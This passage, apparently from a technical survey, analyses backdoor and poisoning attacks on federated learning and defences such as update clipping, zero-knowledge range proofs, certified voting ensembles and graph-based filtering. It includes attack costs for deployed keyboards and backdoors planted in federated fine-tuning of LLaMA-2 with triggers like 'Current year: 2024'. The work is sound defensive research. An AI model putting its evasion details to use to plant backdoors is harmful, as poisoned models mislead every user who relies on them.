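Rare targets also resisted a single malicious round under this limit. But a client that attacked in every round gradually planted the backdoor, which passed 50 per cent accuracy after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. On common targets, backdoor accuracy stayed below 10 per cent throughout. The model learned to give the attacker's label to images of random noise almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. An attacker that only poisoned its data, without tampering with its update, did about as well on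 the noise images and somewhat less well on the other rare targets.

Adding a pixel pattern to common targets made them behave like rare ones. Backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10, despite the limit. This fits the BackFed results, where clipping did little against a fixed patch when the attackers kept taking part in training. It is harder to reconcile with an experiment by Naseri and colleagues, in which a looser limit of 3 nearly eliminated a backdoor triggered by a single white pixel. One pixel may be harder to learn than a pattern.

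The limit also failed when attackers sent a large enough share of the updates in each round. On digits, a common-target backdoor had almost no success when attackers sent up to 6.6 per cent of the updates, but it worked more than half the time at 26.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed to send 50 per cent.

Lycklama and colleagues conclude that limits on update size offer important protection in practice, because a persistent attacker would need more than 1 per cent of clients, which in a large system means hundreds of thousands of devices. Their experiments do not establish that threshold, since they put an attacker in every round. Wang and colleagues had already planted the Swedish-7 backdoor with 0.33 per cent of clients and a clipping limit of 2. The case for limits is stronger against one-round attacks, which they stopped on every target.

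### What the proofs cost

Generating a length proof for 262,000 parameters took 157 seconds on a 16-core cloud machine and 514 seconds on a two-core one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client's proof. Each client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update, mostly because RoFL needs separate commitments for every parameter.

The upload size and proving time grow in proportion to the size of the model. For a Gboard model with 1.4 million parameters, a client like the weaker machine would upload 400 megabytes per round and spend about 45 minutes on the proof, two and a half times as long as a whole round of Google's Japanese keyboard model.

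For per-parameter limits, RoFL can check a random sample of parameters, which the server picks after the clients have sent their commitments. Clients then provide range proofs for those parameters only. If 0.5 per cent of an update's parameters break the limit, checking about 3,700 leaves a one in a hundred million chance of missing them all. Sampling reduced the client's time for 262,000 parameters from 154 to 9 seconds, although the upload stayed at 51 megabytes. It does not work for length limits, because one unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around.

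An attacker might evade the sample by enlarging only a few parameters. In a one-round attack on green cars, the backdoor always worked when the attacker enlarged at least 10 per cent of the parameters and never worked at 2 per cent or less. The 0.5 per cent assumption therefore leaves some margin, at least for the attacks tested. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about sampling. They argue, about a different system, that a large change to one or a few entries can be enough to corrupt a model.

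### Cheaper proofs and a second server

ACORN, developed mostly at Google, checks every parameter but needs only one 256-bit commitment for the whole update. It also proves ranges differently, using the fact that a whole number $x$ lies between 0 and 7 exactly when $4x(7-x)+1$ is a sum of three squares. For A's parameter, 3, the expression equals 49, or 36 + 9 + 4. For C's parameter, 40, it equals −5,279, which cannot be a sum of squares because it is negative. The client proves that it knows the three squares, and also proves a looser bound that rules out wrapping around.

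*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) avoids these expensive proofs by splitting each update between two servers run by separate organisations, as the private version of FLAME does. The servers check the update's length together. Clients also supply random values that speed up the calculation, and the servers test these values before using them.

The table compares the three systems on the models from RoFL's tests, with each system enforcing a limit on update length. Each cell gives the seconds added to a round, excluding local training, followed by the upload per client. ACORN's times cover only the client's work, while the others include the server's.

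| Model | Parameters | RoFL | ACORN | ELSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 129 s, 5.6 MB | 5 s, 0.04 MB | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 278 s, 18 MB | 18 s, 0.1 MB | 1.9 s, 10 MB |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 2,229 s, 80 MB | 79 s, 0.5 MB | 7.3 s, 44 MB |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 4,742 s, 237 MB | 235 s, 1.5 MB | 18 s, 131 MB |

(The RoFL paper labels its bandwidth figures as per client per round, but they match its other measurements only as totals for 48 clients over all rounds. The table divides them accordingly, and uses a correction by Rathee and colleagues for the last row.)

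ELSA is the fastest by far, but it relies on a second server. Updates stay private as long as one server is honest. A malicious server can still corrupt the total and the length check, so the limit holds only when both servers follow the protocol. Lycklama and colleagues report, from conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up independent servers, even with help from a non-profit.

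Single-server systems differ in what happens after a client cheats. The tested version of ACORN can detect cheating but then has to abandon the round, so one malicious client could keep stalling the training. A second version identifies cheaters and leaves them out, but needs more exchanges of messages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) puts this at 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 clients and reduces it to three, with about 1.6 times as much computation for each client. Fewer exchanges matter on phones because the server has to wait for slow devices each time.

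RoFL and the first version of ACORN are meant to keep updates private even from a server that breaks the protocol, but Ma and colleagues say in Armadillo that nobody has proved they do so once the input checks are added. Armadillo's own privacy guarantee holds only against a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

### Checks in deployed systems

RoFL, ACORN, ELSA and Armadillo are research prototypes. Some operators have run two-server systems to collect statistics, and Rathee and colleagues cite analytics for Covid-19 exposure notifications and Firefox's telemetry as examples. Firefox used Prio, which can check hidden contributions, but used it to add up usage statistics, not to train a model.

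Google has moved towards trusted hardware instead. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), by Google researchers, proposed it as a way forward for federated learning. InfoQ reported in March 2025 that Google was using it in Gboard to discover new words in more than 900 languages. The production training system that Daly and colleagues described in 2026 also relies on it. Inside the hardware, a program can decrypt each contribution, measure it and clip it in the ordinary way, so the client does not have to prove anything. The operator and users have to trust the hardware, however, and researchers regularly find ways to extract information from such hardware.

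For that reason, Google has also combined the two approaches. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a form of secure aggregation that runs inside trusted hardware and needs only one message from each phone (*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, 2026). It will collect statistics on how well Android's on-device safety features work. The hardware decrypts only the total, so a program inside it cannot measure a single phone's contribution, and limiting that contribution would again require something like a range proof. Gascón and Raykova both worked on ACORN, but they mention no such check in the announcement, though Google may have one that it has not described.

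## Certified defences: CRFL and voting among many models

Researchers test most defences by attacking them, but a defence that survives those attacks can still fail against the next one. FLAME held up in its original tests and then failed in BackFed. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular input, no attack below a stated size can change the model's prediction. Krum also has a proof, but it does not cover individual predictions.

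If the size of an attack is the number of malicious clients, the promise is

$$F(C', x) = F(C, x) \quad\text{for every } C' \text{ that differs from } C \text{ in at most } m \text{ clients}$$

where $F(C, x)$ is the label that a system trained on the clients $C$ gives to the input $x$. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system labels correctly and whose certificate covers $m$ malicious clients. If it is 80 per cent at $m = 20$, the system gets at least 80 per cent of the test inputs right whatever those 20 clients do, even if they use an attack that nobody has invented yet.

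### Noisy copies of one model

In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) measure an attack by its trigger instead. Their certificate gives a radius, the length of the largest change to the poisoned examples that it covers. Three of the four researchers had earlier designed the split-trigger attack.

In each round of CRFL, the server averages the clients' updates as usual. It then clips the global model, scaling it down if its norm exceeds a limit, and adds a little random noise to every parameter. Because CRFL clips the model after averaging, rather than clipping each client's update as Sun and colleagues did, the server never needs to see individual updates.

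When training ends, the server makes 1,000 copies of the final model and adds different noise to each. To classify an input, it runs every copy and returns the most common prediction. If a backdoor has changed the model's parameters only slightly, the noisy copies of the backdoored model are much like those of a clean one, so a class that wins by a large margin among the backdoored copies would also win among the clean ones.

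The radius depends on that lead and on the attack. For $R$ attackers who all behave alike, it simplifies to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{R\,\beta\,q}\cdot\frac{1}{c\,p\,\tau\,s}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{v_1}-\sqrt{v_2})^2\right)}{2\,\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\beta$ the boost factor and $q$ the poisoned share of each attacker's data. Each attacker has weight $p$ in the average and trains for $\tau$ steps of size $s$. The constant $c$ bounds how strongly training can react to a change in an example. The leading class gets at least a share $v_1$ of the votes, and the runner-up at most $v_2$. The product runs over the rounds after the attack, where $\rho_t$ is the limit on the model's norm and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Doubling any one of the number of attackers, their boost factor or the poisoned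 share of their data halves the radius.

In the MNIST experiment, one client in 20 poisoned 5 per cent of its data and attacked in round 10 with a boost factor of 10. If the leading class has 70 per cent of the votes and the runner-up 10 per cent, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, so the certificate would cover a one-pixel trigger but not a white square of four pixels, which has length 2. The trigger in the experiment had a length of only 0.1.

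Xie and colleagues also tested CRFL on loan records and on a larger set of handwritten letters and digits. More noise during training gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Replacing the average with a form of the geometric median gave much larger radii, because the median assigned the attackers very low weights.

In theory, the radius should grow without limit as honest rounds follow the attack, but it did not grow in the experiments. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, but their settings seem to explain it better. The limit on the model's length was about 300 times the standard deviation of the noise, which makes each factor in the product practically equal to 1, so no realistic number of rounds would change the radius. Even at a ratio of 3, each round would still contribute a factor of 0.997, and the noise added to the 7,850 parameters of the digit model would be about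 30 times as long as the model.

### Conditions on CRFL's certificate

The proof requires a convex model, one whose training error has no local minimum worse than the global minimum. All the experiments used logistic regression, which has a single layer. Xie and colleagues leave open how to compute the constant $c$ efficiently for general neural networks.

The proof also requires every attacker to act only once, in the same round, and to behave honestly afterwards. Xie and colleagues say it could be extended to attacks at regular intervals. In their experiments, the attackers changed the input and, as a backdoor requires, the label, but the certificate counts only the change to the input. The operator must also assume values for the number of attackers, their boost factor and their poisoned data, all of which the attackers choose. In the MNIST example, two attackers with a boost factor of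 100 would reduce the radius from 1.3 to 0.06.

Later tests suggest that these conditions matter. Under a stronger attack in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), CRFL could not certify any test input against a trigger longer than 0.0035. Changing one pixel by one of the usual 256 shades is already a change of 0.0039 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When Fang and Chen raised the noise until the certified radius covered their trigger, CRFL stopped the attack, but with a "huge sacrifice on accuracy".

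### A vote among models trained on different clients

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) certifies that a prediction will stay the same with up to a certain number of malicious clients, whatever those clients do. The method trains many global models, each on a small random group of clients, and classifies each input by a vote among the models. A malicious client can influence only the models whose groups include it.

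Suppose there are 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, and each model trains on ten. The chance that a random group contains no malicious client is

$$\frac{\binom{990}{10}}{\binom{1000}{10}} \approx 0.904$$

so the attackers touch about 9.6 per cent of the models. In the worst case, every one of those models would have voted for the right label and now votes for the runner-up. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead shrinks by up to 19.2 percentage points. If 65 per cent of the models choose "7" and 30 per cent choose "1", ten malicious clients cannot change the result. If the split is 55 to 40, they might. Cao and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the individual models are trained.

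There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten clients from 1,000, so they trained 500 models and estimated the vote from those, with a 0.1 per cent chance of any wrong certificate. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88 per cent with 20 malicious clients. It fell to zero at 61 because, after allowing for the error in the estimate, even a unanimous vote of 500 models is certified only up to 60 malicious clients. Training a model on every possible group would raise the limit to 66, because beyond that more than half the groups would include a malicious client.

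Smaller groups raise this limit. One version of the defence in *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a hash of each client's user ID to place the client permanently in one of a fixed number of separate groups, so each malicious client can spoil at most one model. The table compares the two designs for 1,000 clients.

| Malicious clients | Random groups of ten: models touched | Lead needed | 500 separate groups: most models touched | Lead needed |
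|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 19.2 points | 2% | 4 points |
| 20 | 18.4% | 36.7 points | 4% | 8 points |
| 60 | 46.3% | 92.6 points | 12% | 24 points |
| 100 | 65.3% | impossible | 20% | 40 points |

With 500 separate groups and 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy on MNIST was 81 per cent. It was at most 74 per cent when the clients held uneven data.

Each model in this design is trained on data from about two clients, or about 120 images in total, which is enough for recognising digits but not for harder tasks. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 100 clients in 20 groups, so even a unanimous vote could tolerate no more than ten malicious clients. Small groups also weaken secure aggregation, because in a group of two it hides each client's update by combining it with only one other.

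Clients do no more work than usual during training, because each trains one model and the small groups converge in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single global model. Using the trained models takes more storage and computation. A keyboard with 500 models of 1.4 million parameters each would have to store 700 million parameters and run every model for each suggestion.

### The loss of accuracy

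In their 2021 comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6 per cent accuracy for plain averaging, 74.2 per cent for the ensemble and 64.1 per cent for CRFL. The ensemble loses accuracy because each model is trained on few clients, and CRFL loses it because of clipping and noise. CRFL also provides no certificate here, because its proof does not cover neural networks, and a model that is 86.6 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 must be one.

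Which of the two defences performs better depends on their settings. In the FLCert experiments, CRFL was more accurate than the ensemble on all five datasets when there were no attackers. With one malicious client, CRFL's certified accuracy was zero, because that client could change its data without limit and CRFL certifies only against changes of limited size.

### Certificates since 2022

Several later methods certify more, but they have not been shown to recover the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives certificates from differential privacy. Stronger privacy tightened the guaranteed limit on an attack's damage but did not always certify more predictions, because it also made the model less useful.

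Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, build on CRFL. Their server gives less weight to clients whose past updates closely resemble one another, on the theory that attackers, unlike honest clients, share a goal. It then takes a weighted geometric median before clipping the model and adding noise. They prove this gives a larger certified radius than before, but tested the method only on predicting whether borrowers repay loans.

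The newest voting method is designed for clients with very different data. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, tested 100 clients who each held only two of the ten classes. Groups of clients chosen at random may have no data for some classes, and models trained on them vote badly. CARVY-FL has every client train for one pass over its data, sorts the clients by their updates, and builds groups that mix the different types. On MNIST, with 50 training images per client, it kept certified accuracy above 80 per cent with up to five malicious clients, while FLCert did so with up to two. With no attackers, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 90.2 and 89.7 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, CARVY-FL also tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert.

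Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients could alter their first updates to influence how CARVY-FL's server groups them. The certificate does not account for this. Its proof assumes that a malicious client affects only its own group, but a false first update might also change which honest clients are grouped together. FLCert avoids this problem by grouping clients by hashed ID. CARVY-FL is also incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

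These experiments used digits, clothing and loan records, so they give no evidence that the loss of 12 to 22 points on CIFAR-10 has shrunk. Other researchers have applied voting to new kinds of task. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes agents that choose actions by a majority vote among several trained policies.

### Attacks above the certified size

A certificate gives no guarantee once there are more malicious clients than it covers, though the model may still survive. In *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), an attack on FLCert with CIFAR-10 had a measured impact of 83.3 per cent when a tenth of the clients were malicious, and 86.5 per cent when a fifth were. FLCert certified many MNIST images against shares this large, so certification on digits is little evidence of robustness on a harder task.

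If the clean models would have mislabelled a photograph, a certificate only guarantees that attackers cannot change the wrong label. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct predictions but, like ordinary accuracy, it hardly reflects the rare inputs that edge-case attacks target.

The number of malicious clients that a vote can tolerate depends on the number of models, not the number of clients. With 500 separate groups, it can never exceed 250, which is a quarter of 1,000 clients but only about 0.003 per cent of the 8.5 million phones that contributed to Google's Japanese keyboard model. Each group would contain about 17,000 of those phones, and the proof assumes that a single malicious phone compromises its group's model.

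This is far too pessimistic for a group whose server clips updates, since one phone in 17,000 could then hardly move the model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that FLCert does not use such knowledge. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) takes a step towards using it by calculating how much poisoning each model can withstand before its vote changes. With robust models, a few large groups gave stronger guarantees than many small ones, which might also reduce the loss of accuracy. So far the method covers only centralised training and attackers who change nothing but labels.

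## Attackers in deployed systems

Whether voting, clipping or filtering protects a deployed service well enough depends on how many of its clients an attacker could control. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that most studies of poisoning had assumed attackers far stronger than any real service would face.

### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which try to make a model worse on every input. They compared the settings in earlier work on these attacks with the ranges they considered practical for phones and similar devices:

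| | Earlier studies | Practical range |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50 to 100 | Thousands to 10 billion |
| Selected per round | All | A small fraction |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.01% |
| Malicious share, data poisoning | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.1% |
| Poisoned examples on each malicious client | About as many as an honest client holds | Up to 100 times as many |

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. The practical ranges are estimates from surveys and from discussions among specialists, including a 2020 workshop at Google, rather than counts of hijacked phones.

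The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker must take over each phone completely. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, removing the restrictions on changing system software. They could also rent phones that someone else has already hijacked, or hijack new ones through a popular app. The phones must then get past malware scanners and Google's checks on device integrity. The attacker also needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change. Data poisoning doesn't change the phone's software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues allow the attacker ten times as many phones.

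They add that anyone with such a team and so many phones could use them to steal passwords, commit advertising fraud or spread ransomware. The team could also mimic a poisoned model by changing how the app behaves on the phones it controls, but this would affect only those phones, while a poisoned global model reaches every user.

At $25 each, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. But Google trains separate keyboard models for each language and country, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. They estimate that about 16.6 million phones could take part in training the Brazilian model, and only 0.83 million the one for Portugal. In Portugal, 0.01 per cent is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,000, and 0.1 per cent is 830 phones, at about $21,000. The price of devices therefore does little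 to protect a small country's model. Integrity checks and the need for reverse engineering are bigger obstacles, but an attacker who poisons the data can largely avoid both.

### Ten points lost to a handful of clients

The 2021 experiments simulated 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits; 1,000 for CIFAR-10; and 5,000 for Purchase, a set of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the server selected 50 clients per round for 500 rounds. The data-poisoning attackers changed the labels on their examples. The model-poisoning attackers trained the global model to increase its error, then enlarged the resulting update as far as the server's rule allowed.

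With plain averaging and no defence, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST. From a baseline of 82.3 per cent, model poisoning lowers accuracy by about two points and data poisoning by about five. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

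Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice is hard to accept if the introduction's figures are right. In those figures, three or four clients out of 34,000 reduce accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent, which means 60 per cent more errors. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would be significant for a commercial service, because a competitor could benefit from it.

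The result also depends on when the server selected the malicious clients. Without a defence, a model-poisoning attacker can multiply its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, which ruins the model as soon as the server selects one malicious client. With 50 places per round, one of FEMNIST's three or four malicious clients would be selected about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the whole run. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model ruined in round 300 would still get credit for its accuracy in round 299. An operator could go back to the earlier model, but the next malicious client selected would ruin it again.

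Real services select many more clients per round, so attackers would appear sooner. With the same share of malicious clients, a round of 6,500 phones, the size Gboard uses, would include at least one attacker nearly half the time. Training with plain averaging would therefore probably face an attacker within the first few rounds.

The results for simple defences are more convincing. Attackers who controlled 1 per cent of clients, 100 times the practical limit for model poisoning, lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, clipping lost up to five points of accuracy, while the other two defences lost none. Clipping takes the server about as much computation as plain averaging, but Multi-Krum takes more because it compares every pair of updates.

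### From lower accuracy to backdoors

None of these attacks planted a backdoor. The estimates of how many phones an attacker could control still apply to backdoor attacks, because a phone costs the same whatever the attacker does with it. The accuracy results do not apply, because an untargeted attacker has to outweigh the honest clients on inputs they all train on, whereas hardly any honest client trains on the rare inputs of an edge-case backdoor.

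Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, where they write that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite leading defences but has no effect on overall accuracy even when the server has no defence. Their recommendation to limit how much data each client contributes works against untargeted data poisoning because that attack needs large amounts of data, but it is less useful against backdoors. The 2020 backdoor on Southwest planes needed only 784 images, within the 50 to 1,000 examples they consider typical for an honest client.

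The sampling argument does apply to backdoors. If 0.01 per cent of phones are malicious and the server selects 1,000 at random, it picks a malicious phone in about one round in ten. With clipping and equal weights, that phone can move the global model by at most a thousandth of the clipping limit. In the tests with an all-knowing attacker, one malicious client among 20 was enough to defeat clipping. That client takes part in every round and can move the model by up to a twentieth of the limit each time. This is 50 times as far and ten times as often, so its influence over a long run is 500 times as large.

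A backdoor on common inputs would probably need far more than 0.01 per cent of clients, because honest training would undo each small change long before the attackers could make the next. It is less clear whether that share is too small for rare inputs. In the experiments described earlier, the smallest share of clients that planted a backdoor despite clipping was 0.33 per cent, for the Swedish 7s. That is 33 times the practical limit for model poisoning but only about three times the limit for data poisoning. A smaller share would slow the attack, and might stop it if ordinary training removes the backdoor faster than the attackers can renew it.

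### What Gboard does

*Federated Learning in Practice* lists Gboard features that use federated learning, including next-word prediction, longer suggested phrases and emoji suggestions. Android's smart text selection also uses it, and Apple and Meta have built their own production systems. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that such applications combined client updates only by plain averaging.

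Google has published the most detail about Gboard. Xu and colleagues reported that by 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had formal differential privacy guarantees, and that Google required them for every future language model in the keyboard. Each training round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones. Each phone clipped its update, to a length of 5 for the British English model, and the server added noise to the sum. These steps were meant to stop the model from memorising what any one person typed, but they also limit what an attacker can do.

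The noise had a standard deviation of 35, seven times the clipping limit, which is enough to hide a single malicious phone that pushes the sum by 5 in one direction. A persistent group could exceed the noise. If 0.01 per cent of phones were malicious, they would send about 1,300 updates over 2,000 rounds, which could add up to 6,500 if they all pointed the same way. Google's algorithm adds noise to the running total of the updates and keeps that noise from growing much, so after 2,000 rounds the noise in any one direction would be only a little over 100. Stopping such a group would depend on honest updates counteracting the malicious ones.

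The formal guarantee does not help much either, because it applies to one phone at a time. Under the measure Google uses, it weakens with the square of the number of colluding phones, so it is 10,000 times weaker for 100 phones.

The published method also has each phone clip its own update, and Xu and colleagues say their guarantee covers "well-behaved clients". A hijacked phone could skip the clipping and send a boosted update. The server could check the length of each update for most of the models, although the published algorithm doesn't include this step. It could not do so for the US English and Spanish models, because Google also trained them with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

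Each phone also enforces the limit on how often it takes part, using a timer that makes it wait two to six days before joining again. This limited honest phones to between two and eight turns in training a model. A hijacked phone might ignore the timer as well, which would raise the attacker's share of updates above their share of phones. The 2023 design therefore defended against model poisoning by relying on Google's checks that a phone's software was intact. Data poisoning leaves the software intact, so the clipping and the timer still apply.

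In the newer design that Daly and colleagues describe, attackers can only poison data. The relevant share is then 0.1 per cent, which is ten times higher, but data poisoning gives attackers far less control.

All the backdoors described above come from researchers' simulations. Xu and colleagues tested more than twenty keyboard models on real users and mention no attack on them, and Shejwalkar and colleagues describe no backdoor in a working federated service either. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoor hardly changes the accuracy figures that operators watch, and an operator who found one would have little reason to publicise it.

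### Training among a few organisations

A malicious member of a consortium of hospitals or banks has a large and constant share of the updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical here because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and a member who cheated or hacked another would risk a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Stealing data requires only brief access to a bank's systems, while a model-poisoning attacker would have to remain inside them throughout training.

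These are reasons to expect few attempts, but they would not limit the damage from a successful one. Perhaps a dishonest employee with access to the training software could do what an outside hacker could not. The argument is also stronger for banks under close supervision than for a loose group of companies with no other reason to trust each other.

They did consider data poisoning by an organisation's own customers or patients. In their tests with 50 organisations, it had no effect on the model's accuracy even with plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across the organisations or concentrated in a few. Again, they measured overall accuracy and did not test for backdoors.

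*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a small network with no central server, where each participant exchanges models directly with its neighbours. One attacker among 16 participants planted a pixel-pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 that worked more than 60 per cent of the time on average across the honest participants' models. On the models of the attacker's direct neighbours, it ended up working more than 80 per cent of the time.

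The ARGUS defence uses the fact that several neighbours receive the same malicious model. Each neighbour tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model and compares it with the others' reconstructions. These look alike if the model contains a backdoor, but look like random patterns if the model is unusual only because its owner's data are unusual. In the second case, the neighbours accept the model. ARGUS cut backdoor accuracy from over 70 per cent to below 7 per cent while keeping ordinary accuracy within five percentage points of a defence given the attackers' identities. It was designed for small, compact triggers on images, so it does not cover backdoors on naturally rare inputs.

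Many organisations would start from a pretrained model and adapt only part of it. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), ten clients fine-tuned only the last layer of a sketch classifier, which held 12,810 of its 970,762 parameters. A pixel-pattern backdoor worked 21.9 per cent of the time with three malicious clients, and only 54.7 per cent of the time when all ten were malicious. The small number of adjustable parameters probably limits how well clients can teach the model either its intended task or a backdoor.

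Starting from a trained model also makes FLTrust easier to use, because the server can keep the clean examples it needs from the original training data. With 1,000 of these examples, FLTrust reduced backdoor accuracy to 1.8 per cent when three clients were malicious and 4.0 per cent when five were, with no measurable loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt a large language model to their private documents. They usually freeze the model and train a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of training in a system of ten clients, all taking part in every round. The clients trained 16.8 million added parameters on top of LLaMA-2, which has about 6.7 billion. In the main experiments, up to four malicious clients poisoned half of their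 data and multiplied their updates by 1.2.

In one task, the attackers wanted the model to answer questions normally but respond with an insult when a question contained a trigger. The table shows how often this worked under plain averaging. The first three columns of results come from a test that varied the number of malicious clients, and the last comes from the main experiment.

| Trigger | One malicious client | Two | Three | Up to four |
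|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd word | 13% | 15% | 73% | 71% |
| Three odd words together | 37% | 24% | 62% | 92% |
| Any one of three words | 0% | 2% | 20% | 53% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 0% | 2% | 31% | 44% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 0% | 36% | 4% | 81% |
| Average | 10% | 16% | 38% | 68% |

A lone attacker with a tenth of the clients usually failed, although that share is 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning on phones. The averages are a safer guide than individual results, which vary a good deal. For example, "Discussing OpenAI" worked far better with two attackers than with three.

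Boosting did not make the lone attacker succeed. When malicious clients doubled their updates, the model collapsed and repeated "2024 2024" in its answers. Full model replacement with ten equally weighted clients would require multiplying the update by ten. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2018 that a word predictor stayed accurate even when the attacker boosted more than necessary, but on this evidence their attack does not carry over to fine-tuning language models. Chen and colleagues also say that the 2018 method of scaling a disguised update often makes these models unusable.

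FLAME did not help in the main experiment. With it, the five insult backdoors worked between 49 and 88 per cent of the time, and four of them worked slightly more often than without it. It caught only 16 per cent of the malicious updates and wrongly discarded half of the honest ones. Chen and colleagues' own defence, FedGraph, looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, on the assumption that attackers share a goal and honest clients do not. It links every pair of clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then discards clients with an unusual position in the resulting network. On the insult task it caught 95.5 per cent of malicious updates, discarded 2.3 per cent of honest ones and reduced the success rate of all five backdoors to zero.

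FedGraph caught a lone attacker only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, because the attacker had no accomplice with similar updates. Chen and colleagues argue that a lone attacker achieves little anyway. They did not test attackers who make their updates differ from one another, the obvious way to evade FedGraph.

The models may also have worked poorly in general. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and lower is better. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 255,749 for plain averaging and 353 for FedGraph. LLaMA-2 chooses among 32,000 text fragments, so a model that guessed at random would score 32,000. Either the measurement was wrong or the model trained with plain averaging was badly broken, in which case it is not a convincing example of a hidden backdoor.

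Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested a backdoor attack that needs no malicious clients. Ten honest organisations train on material from public websites or crowd workers, into which an attacker has planted poisoned examples. The trigger could be as ordinary as "Firstly" at the start of a question. When a tenth of all training data carried the trigger, spread evenly over the clients, the backdoor worked between 93 and nearly 100 per cent of the time on two seven-billion-parameter language models. With only 2 per cent poisoned, it still worked more than 70 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

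The ranges given by Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for this much poisoned data. If 0.1 per cent of an organisation's users are malicious and each contributes 100 times as much data as the average user, they supply about 9 per cent of all the examples. Capping each user's contribution at the average would reduce this to 0.1 per cent, far below the smallest share that Zhao and colleagues report as effective. Such a cap did little against rare-input backdoors, but it might help here because the attacker needs many poisoned examples.

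The backdoor also worked more often when more clients held poisoned data, rising from less than 1 per cent of the time with one client in ten to more than 60 per cent with four in ten. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that groups updates by their frequency patterns, kept the success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. FreqFed had failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where at most four clients in ten were malicious. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues gave all the clients similar data, which makes a poisoned minority easier to spot. Both filters failed once most clients held some poisoned data, because they treat the majority of updates as normal.
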